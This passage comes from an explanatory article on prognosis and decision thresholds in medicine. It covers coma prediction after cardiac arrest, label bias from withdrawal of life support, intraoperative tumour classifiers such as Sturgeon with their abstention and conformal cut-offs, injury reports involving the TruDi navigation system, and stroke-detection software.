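The guideline requires two signs partly to reduce the chance of a wrong prediction. If two tests each wrongly predict a poor outcome for 5% of the patients who would recover, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong for only 0.25% of those patients. But a sedative still in the blood can both abolish the reflexes and flatten the EEG, so those two signs are a weaker pair than, for example, a flat EEG and a high NSE level, because sedatives don't affect NSE. ILCOR (2026), the international committee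 whose reviews inform the guideline, strongly recommends combining tests, although it rates the certainty of the evidence as very low.

Experts also disagree about timing. The American Heart Association (2025) lists burst suppression as a bad sign only from 72 hours onward and in patients who are not sedated, whereas the European guideline accepts a recording made after 24 hours. An EEG from the second day could therefore count against a patient under the European guideline but not under the American one.

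Whether to withdraw life support depends on the patient's age, other illnesses and wishes as well as the predicted outcome. Resuscitation Council UK, which has adopted the European recommendations, therefore tells doctors to discuss the prognosis and the withdrawal decision separately.

### Why false pessimism is the worse error

If doctors wrongly predict a poor recovery and withdraw life support, a patient who would have recovered dies. Wrongly predicting a good recovery keeps the patient in intensive care for more days, during which the doctors can reconsider. The guideline therefore sets a very high specificity standard for predicting a poor outcome and a less strict one for predicting a good outcome.

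Suppose the harm (H) of withdrawing support from a patient who would recover is 99 times the benefit (B) of withdrawing it from one who wouldn't. By the threshold formula, doctors should then be more than 99% sure of a poor outcome before they withdraw support. In a survey of 640 healthcare providers, 51% said the acceptable false positive rate for withdrawing support was 0.1%, or one in a thousand of the patients who might otherwise recover.

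In practice, doctors make a trade-off with a very large H, although this could look like a rule that forbids any avoidable death whatever the benefit. A few patients recover well despite very high NSE levels, and a cut-off high enough to spare all of them would detect few of the patients who won't recover. Nolan and colleagues therefore suggest that a false positive rate of 1% or 2% is reasonable for a blood marker, provided that other tests agree.

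### What a study without errors can prove

Suppose a study follows n patients who recovered and finds that the test didn't wrongly condemn any of them. If the true false positive rate is f, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − f)ⁿ

A high f would make a clean result very unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any f that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving gives f ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

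If 100 patients recovered and the test was wrong about none of them, the true error rate could still be about 3%. With 300 patients, it could be 1%. To show that the rate is below the 0.1% that most of the surveyed clinicians wanted, researchers would need about 3,000 recovered patients without a single error. Only patients who recovered count towards these totals, so a study of 500 patients in which 400 did badly contributes 100.

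The 2021 version of the two-sign rule made no false predictions of poor outcome in two large tests, but studies of this size can only put upper limits of 1.2% and 3.4% on the true error rate. (These limits come from a slightly more cautious calculation than 3/n.) The true rate may be far lower, though even the 1.2% limit is twelve times the rate most of the clinicians said they would accept.

The calculation also assumes that every patient who could have recovered got the chance to do so.

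### The self-fulfilling prophecy

Suppose doctors believe that a certain EEG pattern means a patient will never wake. Of 200 comatose patients, 100 have the pattern, and 10 of those 100 would recover if treatment continued. The doctors withdraw life support from all 100. The other 100 patients stay on support, and 40 recover.

| | If support had continued | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Recoveries with the pattern | 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
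| Recoveries without the pattern | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |

Withdrawing life support based on this pattern would have led to the deaths of a fifth of the patients who could recover, but in the records the pattern looks like a perfect predictor. Researchers call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the prediction leads to the death that seems to confirm it. Nolan and colleagues cite a 2013 review in which 64 of 73 studies were at risk of this bias.

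If a company trains a model on these 200 records, using each patient's recorded outcome as the label, the model will learn that the pattern is always followed by death. It cannot distinguish a patient whose brain was beyond recovery from one who died because clinicians switched off the ventilator. As with the dental models trained on past extractions, the labels partly reflect clinicians' decisions.

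The labels also include other deaths. Many researchers grade outcomes on a five-point scale, where five is death, and count grades three to five as poor. *Biaxialformer* (2025) uses this scale for an EEG model built on public data from 607 patients. A patient who died of heart failure, or whose family stopped treatment because of the patient's known wishes, would be in the same category as one with severe brain damage. In a European study of 4,646 patients, 4.2% woke up and then died in hospital.

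The usual checks can't reveal the problem. Testing the model on held-out patients doesn't help, because their outcomes come from the same decisions. Testing at another hospital helps only if doctors there decide differently. *Biaxialformer* uses each of five hospitals in turn as the test site, which can show whether a model works with different equipment and patients, but not whether all five hospitals withdrew support too early from the same kind of patient. The model could even be perfectly calibrated, since all the patients it gives a 100% chance of death do die. More records of the same kind would only increase the model's confidence in its mistaken predictions. If doctors then start acting on those predictions, the next set of records will match them even more closely.

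### Ways to break the circle

One remedy is to study places where doctors rarely withdraw support. One of the two large tests of the European rule used a South Korean registry in which doctors had withdrawn treatment from only 12 patients (0.9%). The rule made no false predictions there. This is probably the best evidence in its favour, although the upper limit of 3.4% on the false positive rate implies that only about a hundred of the patients in the calculation recovered. Some bias may also remain where withdrawal is rare, because a doctor who expects a patient to die might treat a new infection less aggressively.

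Another remedy is to hide the test result from the doctors who make the decision. Researchers have done this with blood markers. It is almost impossible with a bedside examination, and Nolan and colleagues consider it unethical to hide an EEG or a scan, because it might show a treatable seizure or swelling. An AI score is easier to hide, because doctors could see the EEG without seeing the score. But if the software mainly relies on patterns that doctors already read as signs of a poor outcome, they may still withdraw support from the same patients.

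Developers could also exclude patients whose doctors withdrew life support, but the remaining patients aren't typical. They include those with better signs and those whose families insisted on continuing, so a model trained on them could be wrong about everyone else.

The thesis *Feature extraction from EEG signals using deep learning* trains a model without using patient outcomes. The model estimates a patient's age from the EEG, and the gap between the estimated and real age, compared with other cardiac arrest patients, serves as the marker. Decisions to withdraw life support can't bias this training because they don't change a patient's recorded age. However, learning what a large gap means for a patient's chance of waking requires comparing it with outcomes, which can reintroduce the same bias.

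### AI models in 2025 and 2026

The most informative recent results come from *DeepCRI* (2026), which describes a bedside system of the same name. The system reads the EEG continuously for the first 36 hours and places each patient in a good, poor or grey zone. It commits itself only after a sustained run of consistent, high-confidence readings, so a brief disturbance shouldn't trigger a verdict. The developers built it with data from 522 patients and tested it on two further groups. The published percentages imply these numbers:

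| | Internal test | Outside test |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 219 | 167 |
| Recovered well | 114 | 61 |
| Did badly | 105 | 106 |
| Poor outcomes correctly predicted | 52 (49.5%) | 39 (36.8%) |
| False predictions of poor outcome | 0 | 1 |
| No verdict | 40 | 67 |

The system produced no false positives in the internal test, but by the 3/n rule its false positive rate could still have been as high as 2.6%. One false positive among the next 61 patients who recovered is therefore not very surprising. Electrical noise from that patient's muscles contributed to the error.

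In the outside test, the system gave 40 patients a poor prognosis, and one of them recovered. Its predictions of poor outcome were right 97.5% of the time, below the 99% threshold in the earlier example. The false positive rate is uncertain because there was only one error, and its published confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 8.7%. These figures could also be too favourable, since a patient who would have recovered but whose doctors withdrew support too early isn't counted among the 61 who recovered.

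The system could be more useful as one sign among several. Even then, a doctor shouldn't count its prediction and a burst-suppression EEG as two separate signs, because both come from the same recording.

It isn't clear that performance at near-zero error has improved much since 2019. Physics World's *AI predicts coma outcome from EEG trace* describes an earlier network from the University of Twente, which used recordings from 661 patients at five hospitals. *Can artificial intelligence improve the diagnosis and prognosis of disorders of consciousness?* reports that this network identified 58% of the poor outcomes at 12 hours with no false positives. The comparison is rough because the two systems were tested on different patients and used different rules for making predictions.

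Many other studies are too small to support a decision to withdraw treatment. *High density EEG and deep learning outcome prediction on the first day* (Pelentritou, Gruaz and Iten, 2026) applied deep learning to first-day recordings from 165 patients at three Swiss hospitals. Even if all 165 had recovered and the model had made no mistakes, its true false positive rate could still be 1.8%.

Models that read brain CT scans have a similar problem. Doctors can judge swelling from the ratio of grey-matter to white-matter density, which falls as the damage gets worse. *Prognostic value of machine learning for brain computed tomography* pooled seven studies with 1,594 patients and found an AUC of 0.813 for machine learning, compared with 0.755 for measuring the ratio by hand. Simple automatic measurement did about as well as machine learning. These AUCs give little information about how the methods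 perform near zero error.

AI may be more useful for patients whose outcome the guideline leaves uncertain. Tests of the 2021 rule left almost half of patients indeterminate, and 21% of those recovered. Xhepa, Degano and colleagues studied this group specifically in *EEG-based machine-learning prognostication in comatose patients with indeterminate outcome after cardiac arrest* (2026). For these patients, a prediction of a good outcome is safer to act on than a prediction of a poor one, because if it is wrong they get extra treatment, which doctors can stop. A model that makes such predictions would still need outside testing, since DeepCRI's sensitivity for good outcomes fell from 94.7% to 67.2% on new patients.

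Combining different kinds of evidence seems better than interpreting one test more cleverly. *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest* describes a prospective international study that will compare a blood marker, EEG and CT, alone and in pairs, with patients' condition at six months.

### The harm of continuing

Continuing life support can also be the wrong decision. Good prediction should prevent needlessly prolonged intensive care as well as premature withdrawal, as *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* points out. A patient with no chance of waking may go through weeks of invasive treatment while the family waits for a recovery that isn't coming. The patient may also survive with damage so severe that he or she would have preferred to die. Most patients with an indeterminate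 outcome eventually do badly.

Driffield (2003), in *Real options theory applied to decision making in health care*, treats the problem as one of option value. Starting life support gives doctors an option to stop it later, with no fixed expiry date. Each day of support brings the patient some expected benefit, which rises or falls as their condition changes, and costs a fixed amount in care (£592 in the example). Withdrawal permanently ends both the benefit and the cost. In the model's solution, doctors continue while the expected benefit is above a threshold and withdraw support when it falls below. In models of this type, it can be right to continue even when today's benefit is less than today's cost, because stopping ends the chance of improvement.

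Some of the model's assumptions are hard to accept. It includes a £10,000 payoff to society when support ends, because the patient's organs may help others. That would make doctors quicker to give up on a patient for someone else's benefit, whereas under the European guideline, doctors consider organ donation only after deciding to withdraw support. Driffield also assumes that no state is worse than death, which makes cost the main harm of continuing support, but acknowledges that people in valuation studies have rated some states as worse than death.

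*The Option Value of Life* (Burri, 2019) argues that staying alive can be worthwhile even with a bleak outlook, because things may turn out better than expected. The argument depends on being able to end one's life later if they don't. That option can disappear after a cardiac arrest, because some patients start breathing without a ventilator but never regain consciousness, and there may then be no machine to switch off.

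### Time-limited trials

A middle course is a time-limited trial of treatment. The doctors and family agree to continue full support for a set number of days, define in advance what would count as improvement or decline, and meet at the end to decide whether to continue.

An example with invented numbers shows when this makes sense. Suppose a good recovery is worth 100 to the patient, death 0, and survival in a state the patient would have refused −20. If support continues indefinitely, the patient has a 15% chance of a good recovery and an 85% chance of surviving in that state. Continuing is then worth 15 − 17 = −2, so if the only alternative were to withdraw support now, doctors should withdraw it.

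A third choice is a ten-day trial, with the patient's discomfort counted as a loss of 2. Assume that everyone who will recover shows signs of it by the tenth day, and that a fifth of the others can by then breathe unaided and survive in the state they would have refused. Doctors withdraw support from the rest. The trial is worth 15 − 2 − 3.4 = 9.6, much better than either of the other choices.

With these values, a doctor who must either withdraw support now or never withdraw it should do so at 83% certainty of a poor outcome. If a trial is possible, the doctor should be about 94% certain before withdrawing support immediately. A patient with two strong unfavourable signs may well be past the 94% threshold, and a trial would then only prolong the dying.

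How long doctors should wait depends on how soon the prognosis becomes clear. *Longitudinal assessment of automated gray-white matter ratio for outcome prediction* (2025) found that the ratio changes differently over time in patients with good and poor outcomes, so a second scan may add information. Some patients also wake late. In three studies that Nolan and colleagues cite, the share who woke 48 hours or more after doctors stopped sedation ranged from 22% to 34%, and 73% to 90% of these late wakers recovered well. The last of them woke on days 11, 12 and 23, and a patient in another study woke on day 29.

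A ten-day trial would have ended too early for at least one patient in each of these studies. Extending every trial to a month would save a few more such patients, but it would also keep on support many others who will never wake, and some of those would lose the chance to have it withdrawn. Whatever limit a hospital chooses, it should record which deaths followed withdrawal, because if support always ends on day ten, the hospital's data will eventually make it look as if nobody wakes later.

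## Decisions during surgery: software that may decline to answer

A surgeon removing a brain tumour usually has to decide within hours how much to take out, whereas doctors can often give a comatose patient more days to show signs of recovery. Removing healthy tissue around the tumour can permanently damage speech, movement or thinking, but any tumour left behind can grow and kill the patient. How these risks compare depends largely on the type of tumour, which surgeons often don't know when they start operating.

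### Why the surgeon needs the tumour type

Vermeulen, Pagès-Gallego and colleagues (2023), in *Ultra-fast deep-learned CNS tumour classification during surgery*, give examples of how the best operation depends on the type of tumour. Doctors consider diffuse midline glioma with a certain mutation incurable, so the surgeon should mainly take a sample for diagnosis and protect the patient's quality of life. With atypical teratoid/rhabdoid tumour (AT/RT), a fast-growing childhood cancer, the surgeon should try to remove everything, because patients tend to do better after complete removal. Medulloblastoma is in between, since removing the last traces seems to add little benefit. Other tumours respond better to non-surgical treatment, and *Rapid brain tumor classification from sparse epigenomic data* describes recognising them as the most immediate use of diagnosis during an operation.

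The evidence for some of these rules is thin. Eelkman Rooda, Sie and colleagues (2026), in *The emerging role of intraoperative nanopore sequencing on the neurosurgical strategy*, point out that the medulloblastoma evidence comes from looking back at old cases. Surgeons often aim to leave less than 1.5 square centimetres of tumour, a limit that McAbee, Laird and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical resection in medulloblastoma*, call "relatively arbitrary". A surgeon who knows the tumour type may therefore still be unsure how much to remove.

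During the operation, a pathologist can freeze a slice of the tumour and look at it under a microscope. This often gives only a broad category, such as "embryonal tumour", which includes both medulloblastoma and AT/RT. A more precise laboratory test takes days or weeks. *ROBIN* (Deacon, Cahyani and colleagues, 2025) reports that results took an average of 33 days in Nottingham. It also describes a child whose surgeons removed only part of a tumour while they waited for the diagnosis. Nineteen days later the tumour turned out to be an ependymoma, which surgeons usually aim to remove completely, and the child needed a second operation.

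That child's surgeons could operate again to remove the rest of the tumor, but nobody can replace healthy brain tissue once it is removed. This is a reason to stop early when the tumor type is in doubt. However, a second operation has its own risks, and an AT/RT can progress quickly in the meantime, so removing too little can also do permanent harm.

### How Sturgeon classifies a tumour

Vermeulen and colleagues built a program called Sturgeon to identify a tumour's type while the surgeon is still operating. It uses DNA methylation, a pattern of small chemical tags on the DNA that differs between tumour types. The standard laboratory test measures these tags at more than 400,000 sites. Sturgeon works with a nanopore sequencer, a small device that reads DNA strands and their tags as they pass through tiny holes. The results arrive strand by strand, so analysis can begin long before sequencing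 is finished. In the time available, though, the device covers only about 0.5% to 4% of the sites, and nobody can predict which ones.

The researchers had few tumours sequenced this way, so they trained the program on simulations. They started with 2,801 laboratory profiles of tumours and healthy tissue with known diagnoses. For each simulation, they picked random stretches of DNA from a profile, kept only the readings from those stretches and flipped 10% of them to imitate errors. They trained four neural networks on 36.8 million of these simulations to recognise 91 classes of tissue from scattered fragments of DNA.

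The surgeon removes a piece of tumour about 5 millimetres across. Laboratory staff extract its DNA in 17 to 20 minutes, prepare it and load it into the sequencer. Each time the sequencer has read another 4,000 strands, a laptop reruns the networks on the data so far. Each network gives a probability for every class, and Sturgeon uses the most confident network's output. If a tumour type reaches 95%, Sturgeon gives that type as its answer. If none does, or if the sample looks like healthy tissue, the result is "unclear" and sequencing can continue.

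The 95% is useful only if Sturgeon is well calibrated. The researchers therefore divided each network's raw scores by a fixed number before converting them to probabilities, a method called temperature scaling. They chose the number that made the probabilities fit a set of cases the network hadn't trained on. In simulated tests, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 2.5 percentage points to 0.2.

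### Simulated and live results

To see what the cut-off does, Vermeulen and colleagues simulated 500 sequencing runs for each of 68 children's tumours that the standard test had classified clearly:

| Sequencing time and cut-off | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes, 80% | 95.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| 25 minutes, 95% | 86.2% | 0.5% | about 13% |
| 50 minutes, 80% | 97.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
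| 50 minutes, 95% | 90.8% | 0.5% | about 9% |

Raising the cut-off at 25 minutes removes three quarters of the errors but leaves the surgeon without an answer about five times as often. Each row of the table summarises 34,000 simulations, but many of these reuse the same tumours. At one time point, two tumours accounted for 141 of the 155 confident errors. The table also leaves out 26 tumours that the standard test failed to classify. Sturgeon was usually right about 11 of these and mostly gave no clear answer for the rest.

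Real sequencing data are a harder test. On 415 sequencing runs from another research group, Sturgeon gave 260 answers with at least 95% confidence, of which 252 were right and 8 were wrong. It gave no confident answer on the other 155 runs. About 3% of its confident answers were therefore wrong, within the 5% that the cut-off allows. Four of the eight errors came from one tumour that the group had sequenced more than once.

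The researchers then ran Sturgeon during 25 operations, 20 on children and 5 on adults. It correctly identified 18 tumours, usually within 90 minutes of receiving the tissue, and did not reach the required confidence for the other 7. Four of those samples contained too little tumour, one was of a type missing from the training data and two were unusual cases.

Eighteen correct answers out of eighteen is encouraging, but the true error rate could still be about 15%, by the same calculation used for coma tests. The trial also couldn't show whether Sturgeon improves surgery, because the researchers told the surgeons the result in only two cases. In both, the pathologist had already suggested an ependymoma, and Sturgeon gave the same diagnosis.

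### Later systems

Deacon and colleagues' system, ROBIN, runs Sturgeon alongside two other classifiers. In 38 of 50 operations in Nottingham (76%), at least two of the three agreed on a confident answer within an hour of sequencing. After 24 hours, ROBIN had classified 45 of the tumours correctly. The surgeons didn't see these results either.

A system called Rapid-CNS2 takes longer but reports more, including mutations that can affect later treatment. According to *Neurooncology*, its developers tested it on 301 samples, 18 of them during surgery, and a full report took about 30 to 40 hours. They also introduced a classifier that covers 184 types. *The transformative impact of ultra-rapid nanopore sequencing in precision medicine* reports that MethyLYZR, a faster system, took 40 minutes and agreed with the diagnosis for all ten biopsies in a simulated surgical setting. Ten biopsies are too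 few to rule out a high error rate.

The Princess Máxima Center, a Dutch children's cancer hospital, has used AI to identify brain tumours during surgery since 2024, according to Utrecht Science Park's *AI and the mission of the Princess Máxima Center*. In *How ‘Sturgeon’ guides the surgeon in pediatric neuro-oncology*, Sie, Eelkman Rooda and colleagues found that Sturgeon, one such system, mostly supported the planned operation but sometimes changed it, and that its use was associated with fewer repeat operations. Other causes, such as improvements in surgery over the same period, could explain this association. Eelkman Rooda and colleagues estimate from early studies that diagnosis of this kind changes the surgeon's strategy in about 10% to 20% of cases. They want future studies to measure neurological damage and patients' own reports, as well as how much tumour surgeons remove.

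### When software should decline to answer

A program that abstains (declines to answer when its confidence is below a set level) avoids some errors but also withholds some correct answers. C. K. Chow worked out the best level in 1970. Let a correct answer cost nothing, a wrong answer cost 1 and declining cost d. If the program's confidence in its best answer is c, that answer has a 1 − c chance of being wrong, so the expected costs are:

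Answer: (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − c

Decline: d

Answering is better when 1 − c is smaller than d, which gives Chow's rule:

**answer only when c > 1 − d**

A cut-off of 95% therefore implies that d is 0.05, so one wrong answer is as bad as twenty refusals, while a cut-off of 80% implies that it is as bad as five. Both cut-offs are in use. Deacon and colleagues count a Sturgeon score as confident from 80%, while *Brain tumor classification from FFPE samples using nanopore methylation sequencing* treats scores between 80% and 95% as a "likely" diagnosis that may need more sequencing.

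In the simulated results at 25 minutes, the better cut-off depends on d, the harm of a refusal relative to that of an error. Per 1,000 runs, the 80% cut-off gives 20 errors and 27 refusals, and the 95% cut-off gives 5 errors and about 133 refusals. If d is 0.05, the total harm is about 21 with the lower cut-off and 12 with the higher one, so the higher cut-off is better. If d is 0.2, the totals are about 25 and 32, so the lower cut-off is better. The totals are equal when d is about 0.14, which means a wrong answer is about seven times as bad as no answer.

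In brain surgery, d depends on what the surgeon can do without the program's answer. It is low when a good pathologist is available, because the surgeon can rely on the frozen slice instead. d also changes during the operation. Surgeons rarely stop to wait for a diagnosis, as Eelkman Rooda and colleagues explain, but they need one before they reach the parts of the brain where cutting is most dangerous. Early on, declining only means waiting for the next few thousand strands, so d is close to zero and the program should require very high confidence. Once the surgeon has reached a dangerous area, there may be no time for more sequencing, and an answer with 85% confidence could be useful.

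Vermeulen and colleagues suggest that 95% may be stricter than necessary when a pathologist weighs the result against the microscope slide and the patient's history. That fits Chow's rule if the pathologist catches some of the program's errors, since each error then does less harm on average. Their suggestion assumes that the pathologist doesn't simply defer to the program.

### Different levels for removing too much and too little

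Chow's simple rule treats all wrong answers as equally bad, but a surgeon's two possible mistakes usually aren't. Let q be the probability that the tumour is of a type that calls for complete removal. Advising complete removal is a mistake with probability 1 − q, and advising limited removal is a mistake with probability q. Comparing each expected cost with d gives two cut-offs:

Advise complete removal when q > 1 − d / (cost of removing too much)

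Advise limited removal when q < d / (cost of removing too little)

Between the two, the program should decline. With d at 0.05 and invented costs for the mistakes, the cut-offs are:

| Cost of removing too much | Cost of removing too little | Advise limited removal | Decline | Advise complete removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | q below 5% | 5% to 95% | q above 95% |
| 1 | 0.25 | q below 20% | 20% to 95% | q above 95% |
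| 0.25 | 1 | q below 5% | 5% to 80% | q above 80% |

The second row could describe a slow-growing tumour next to an area that controls speech, where a second operation could remove whatever the surgeon left. The program needs 95% confidence to recommend the irreversible step but only 80% to recommend holding back. The third row could describe a fast-growing tumour in a place where removing a little extra does limited harm, so the program needs the higher confidence to recommend stopping early. In both cases, a single 95% cut-off would be too strict for one of the two recommendations.

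These cut-offs have the same structure as Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds for testing, with declining in place of the test. If declining does too much harm, the middle range disappears. In the second row this happens when d reaches 0.2. The program should then always answer, and advise complete removal when q is above 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, which is the 1975 treatment threshold. For a surgeon who has to choose on the spot, irreversibility again affects the decision through the harms being weighed.

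Sturgeon applies its cut-off to individual tumour types, even when they call for the same operation. If it gave a tumour a 50% chance of being one subtype of AT/RT and a 46% chance of being another, the result would be "unclear". Yet Eelkman Rooda and colleagues see no good evidence for operating differently on different subtypes of AT/RT, so the combined 96% probability would support complete removal. Adding up the probabilities of all types that call for the same operation would avoid some unnecessary refusals and stop harmless mix-ups between similar types from counting as errors.

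### When high confidence is misleading

Chow's rule only works if the program's reported confidence is accurate. If the program is right only 80% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, each of those answers has an expected loss of 0.2. When the loss from declining, d, is 0.05, the program still answers, even though the expected loss is four times that of declining.

Sturgeon is very well calibrated on simulated data, but live use differs in several ways. Deacon and colleagues found that Sturgeon tended to misclassify tumours overconfidently and to switch from one type to another as sequencing went on. Because the program checks its score repeatedly, a wrong type whose score fluctuates around 95% has several chances to cross the threshold. Requiring the score to stay high over several updates, as DeepCRI does with coma patients, should help. Using the most confident of four separately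 calibrated networks may also inflate the reported confidence.

Too little tumour in the sample seems to be a less dangerous problem. When Vermeulen and colleagues mixed healthy DNA into simulated samples, Sturgeon gave more unclear results but few confident errors. After the fourth live operation, the team started extracting DNA from up to three pieces of tissue where possible, while a pathologist checked which pieces contained enough tumour.

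Tumours of a type absent from the training data are harder to deal with. The 91 probabilities always add up to 100%, and none of them stands for "something else", so the program has to divide the whole 100% among wrong answers. Often no type gets enough to reach the cut-off, as happened in the live case, but the method doesn't guarantee this. If 10 of 100 patients have tumours of unknown types and the program confidently labels half of them, those five answers are all wrong, even if it is perfectly calibrated on the other 90 patients.

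Deacon and colleagues report that tumour types missing from the training data were a common cause of misclassification in ROBIN. *Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors* describes a related failure in two laboratory classifiers, which occasionally gave high-confidence labels to brain lesions that weren't tumours. Acting on such a label could lead a surgeon to remove tissue that should have stayed. Training on more types helps, and a newer classifier correctly classified some of the Nottingham cases, but researchers keep defining new types.

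### What conformal prediction can guarantee

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, works without accurate probabilities. The program lists every type that remains plausible, and the list has a known chance of including the right one.

Suppose a hospital has 99 past patients with known tumour types, none of whom were in the program's training data. For each patient, it calculates a "strangeness" score, which is 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the true type. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and notes the 95th. For a new patient, the program lists every type whose score would be no higher than this 95th score. If the 95th score is 0.9, for example, the list includes every type with a probability of at least 10%.

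If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the strangeness score of the patient's true type is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. So there is at least a 95% chance that it ranks among the first 95, which puts the true type on the list. This holds even if the program is badly calibrated, though a poor program will produce long lists. The surgeon can act on a list with one type, or on a longer list if every type on it calls for the same operation. Otherwise, the program has in effect declined to answer.

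The 95% is an average over patients, so the list could include the true type for 99% of patients with common tumours and only 60% of those with a rare one. A hospital could set a separate cut-off for each type, but it may have seen only a handful of cases of the rare ones. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to lists with only one type, which surgeons are most likely to act on. If 60 of 100 patients get such a list and all five misses are among them, more than 8% of those lists are wrong.

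Conformal prediction doesn't solve the problem of unknown tumours either, because a type that wasn't in the program's training data can't be on the list. The guarantee can also fail if new patients differ from the earlier ones, for instance because another hospital's samples contain less tumour. It also counts all misses equally, so someone still has to decide which mistakes are worse.

### TruDi and the always-visible position

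Surgical navigation systems track an instrument inside the patient's head and normally show its position continuously as a marker. A marker that is several millimetres off can look as definite as an accurate one. In principle, such a system could also abstain by hiding the marker or showing a wide circle when its estimate is unreliable. Losing the marker during a delicate movement could be dangerous, so d might be higher than for a tumour classifier, but the surgeon could at least stop and check.

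*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by Tuoi Tre News in February 2026, describes injuries during operations that used the TruDi Navigation System, which guides surgeons through the sinuses. In 2021 the company Acclarent announced that TruDi would use machine learning to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points. In the roughly three years before that, the FDA had received seven unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards it received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events.

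At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to those reports. Most of the cases allegedly involved TruDi giving surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. In one, fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from the patient's nose, and in another the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One suit claims the product was arguably safer before the change. Another allegation is that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it. Reuters couldn't verify the claims. Acclarent denies them and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which has owned Acclarent since 2024, says there is no credible evidence linking TruDi or its AI to any of the injuries,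 and that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong.

Integra is right about the limits of the reports. The FDA warns that they often lack detail, that several can describe the same incident and that they can't establish blame by themselves. They also don't include the number of operations that went well. If surgeons used TruDi ten times as often after 2021, reports could rise tenfold without any change in the risk per operation. Publicity about the AI might also have made people more likely to report problems. Sinus surgeons work close to the brain and major arteries, so some of these injuries could have happened without any navigation software.

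Because of the same gaps, the reports can't be used to rule out the software as a cause. Investigators would need to compare the instrument's position on the screen with its real position at the time of a particular injury to learn whether the software caused it. To learn whether the AI made TruDi more dangerous overall, they would need injury rates per operation for the versions with and without the AI, in similar patients.

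## Stroke: when delay is the irreversible choice

A surgeon who doubts the position on a navigation screen can usually stop and check. If a doctor treating a stroke stops to check, the patient may lose brain tissue in the meantime, and it doesn't grow back.

Most strokes are ischaemic, meaning a clot blocks an artery and cuts off blood to part of the brain. Doctors can try to reopen the artery in two ways. Thrombolysis uses a drug such as alteplase to dissolve the clot. In thrombectomy, a specialist threads a thin tube through the arteries, usually from the groin, and pulls the clot out. Thrombectomy is mainly for clots in the brain's large arteries (large vessel occlusions).

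Thrombolysis can also cause bleeding in the brain, which can be fatal. Giving the drug to someone whose symptoms come from a migraine is a wrong action, because it exposes that person to this risk with no benefit. Treating a real stroke too late, or not at all, is a missed action. Either error can kill or permanently disable a patient.

### How the benefit of treatment falls with time

Emberson, Lees and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of treatment delay, age, and stroke severity*, pooled the records of 6,756 patients from nine randomised trials of alteplase. They counted a recovery as good if, three to six months after the stroke, the patient had no symptoms or only symptoms that didn't limit activity.

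| Time from start of stroke to treatment | Good recovery with alteplase | Good recovery without | Extra good recoveries per 100 | Extra fatal brain bleeds per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 hours | 32.9% | 23.1% | 9.8 | 2.5 |
| 3 to 4.5 hours | 35.3% | 30.1% | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Over 4.5 hours | 32.6% | 30.6% | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The benefit falls by about half from the first row to the second, and in the third it is small enough that it could be due to chance. The risk of a fatal bleed hardly changes, so a patient who gets the drug later takes about the same risk for a smaller gain. Emberson and colleagues estimate that the benefit reaches zero at 6.3 hours, though the confidence interval runs from 5.0 to 13.8 hours.

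Subtracting the last column from the one before it would count fatal bleeds twice, because a patient who bled to death already counts as someone who didn't recover well. Serious bleeding, fatal or not, affected 6.8% of patients on alteplase and 1.3% of the others. By 90 days, 17.9% of the alteplase group and 16.5% of the others had died, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.07).

The trade-off is harshest for patients with the most severe strokes. For every 100 of them treated, alteplase produced 4.5 extra good recoveries and 6.2 extra fatal bleeds. Some of those who bled would have died of the stroke anyway, and "good recovery" excludes smaller improvements, such as being able to walk with help. A family could still reasonably hesitate over those numbers, but every minute of delay reduces the benefit.

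### What stroke imaging software does

Patients with a suspected stroke have a CT scan, which shows whether the cause is a bleed (in which case alteplase could be disastrous). Many also have CT angiography, in which a dye makes the arteries visible. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* describes how one widely used program, Brainomix 360 Stroke, handles these images. It checks the plain scan for bleeding and damaged tissue, and the angiogram for a clot. If the hospital also does a perfusion scan, the program maps blood flow through the brain.

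These programs are reasonably accurate but not good enough to replace a radiologist. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion*, a meta-analysis of 11 studies with 10,937 patients, found a pooled sensitivity of 87% and specificity of 95%. If 100 of 1,000 scanned patients have a blocked large artery, a program this accurate finds 87 of them, misses 13 and raises 45 false alarms, so about two thirds of its alerts are correct.

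That would be a poor basis for putting a catheter into a patient's brain, but an alert only calls a specialist to look at the scan, and the team can stand down if the alert is wrong. The 13 missed patients are more worrying if doctors take the absence of an alert as reassurance.

In a small reader study, *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography*, 21 British clinicians read 20 cases with and without Brainomix's software. They found blocked arteries more accurately and quickly with the software, but their diagnoses didn't change significantly.

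### Eleven minutes in Houston

The best evidence on whether such software speeds up treatment comes from *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a trial at four stroke centres in the Houston area. Every hospital began without the software's alerts and switched them on at a different date. The researchers chose the order at random, except that the main academic hospital went last because it had more staff to train. This design helps separate the software's effect from improvements happening everywhere anyway.

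The software, made by Viz.ai, analysed each angiogram and sent an alert to the stroke team's phones, on average within five minutes of the scan. The team could also view the images and message each other in the same app.

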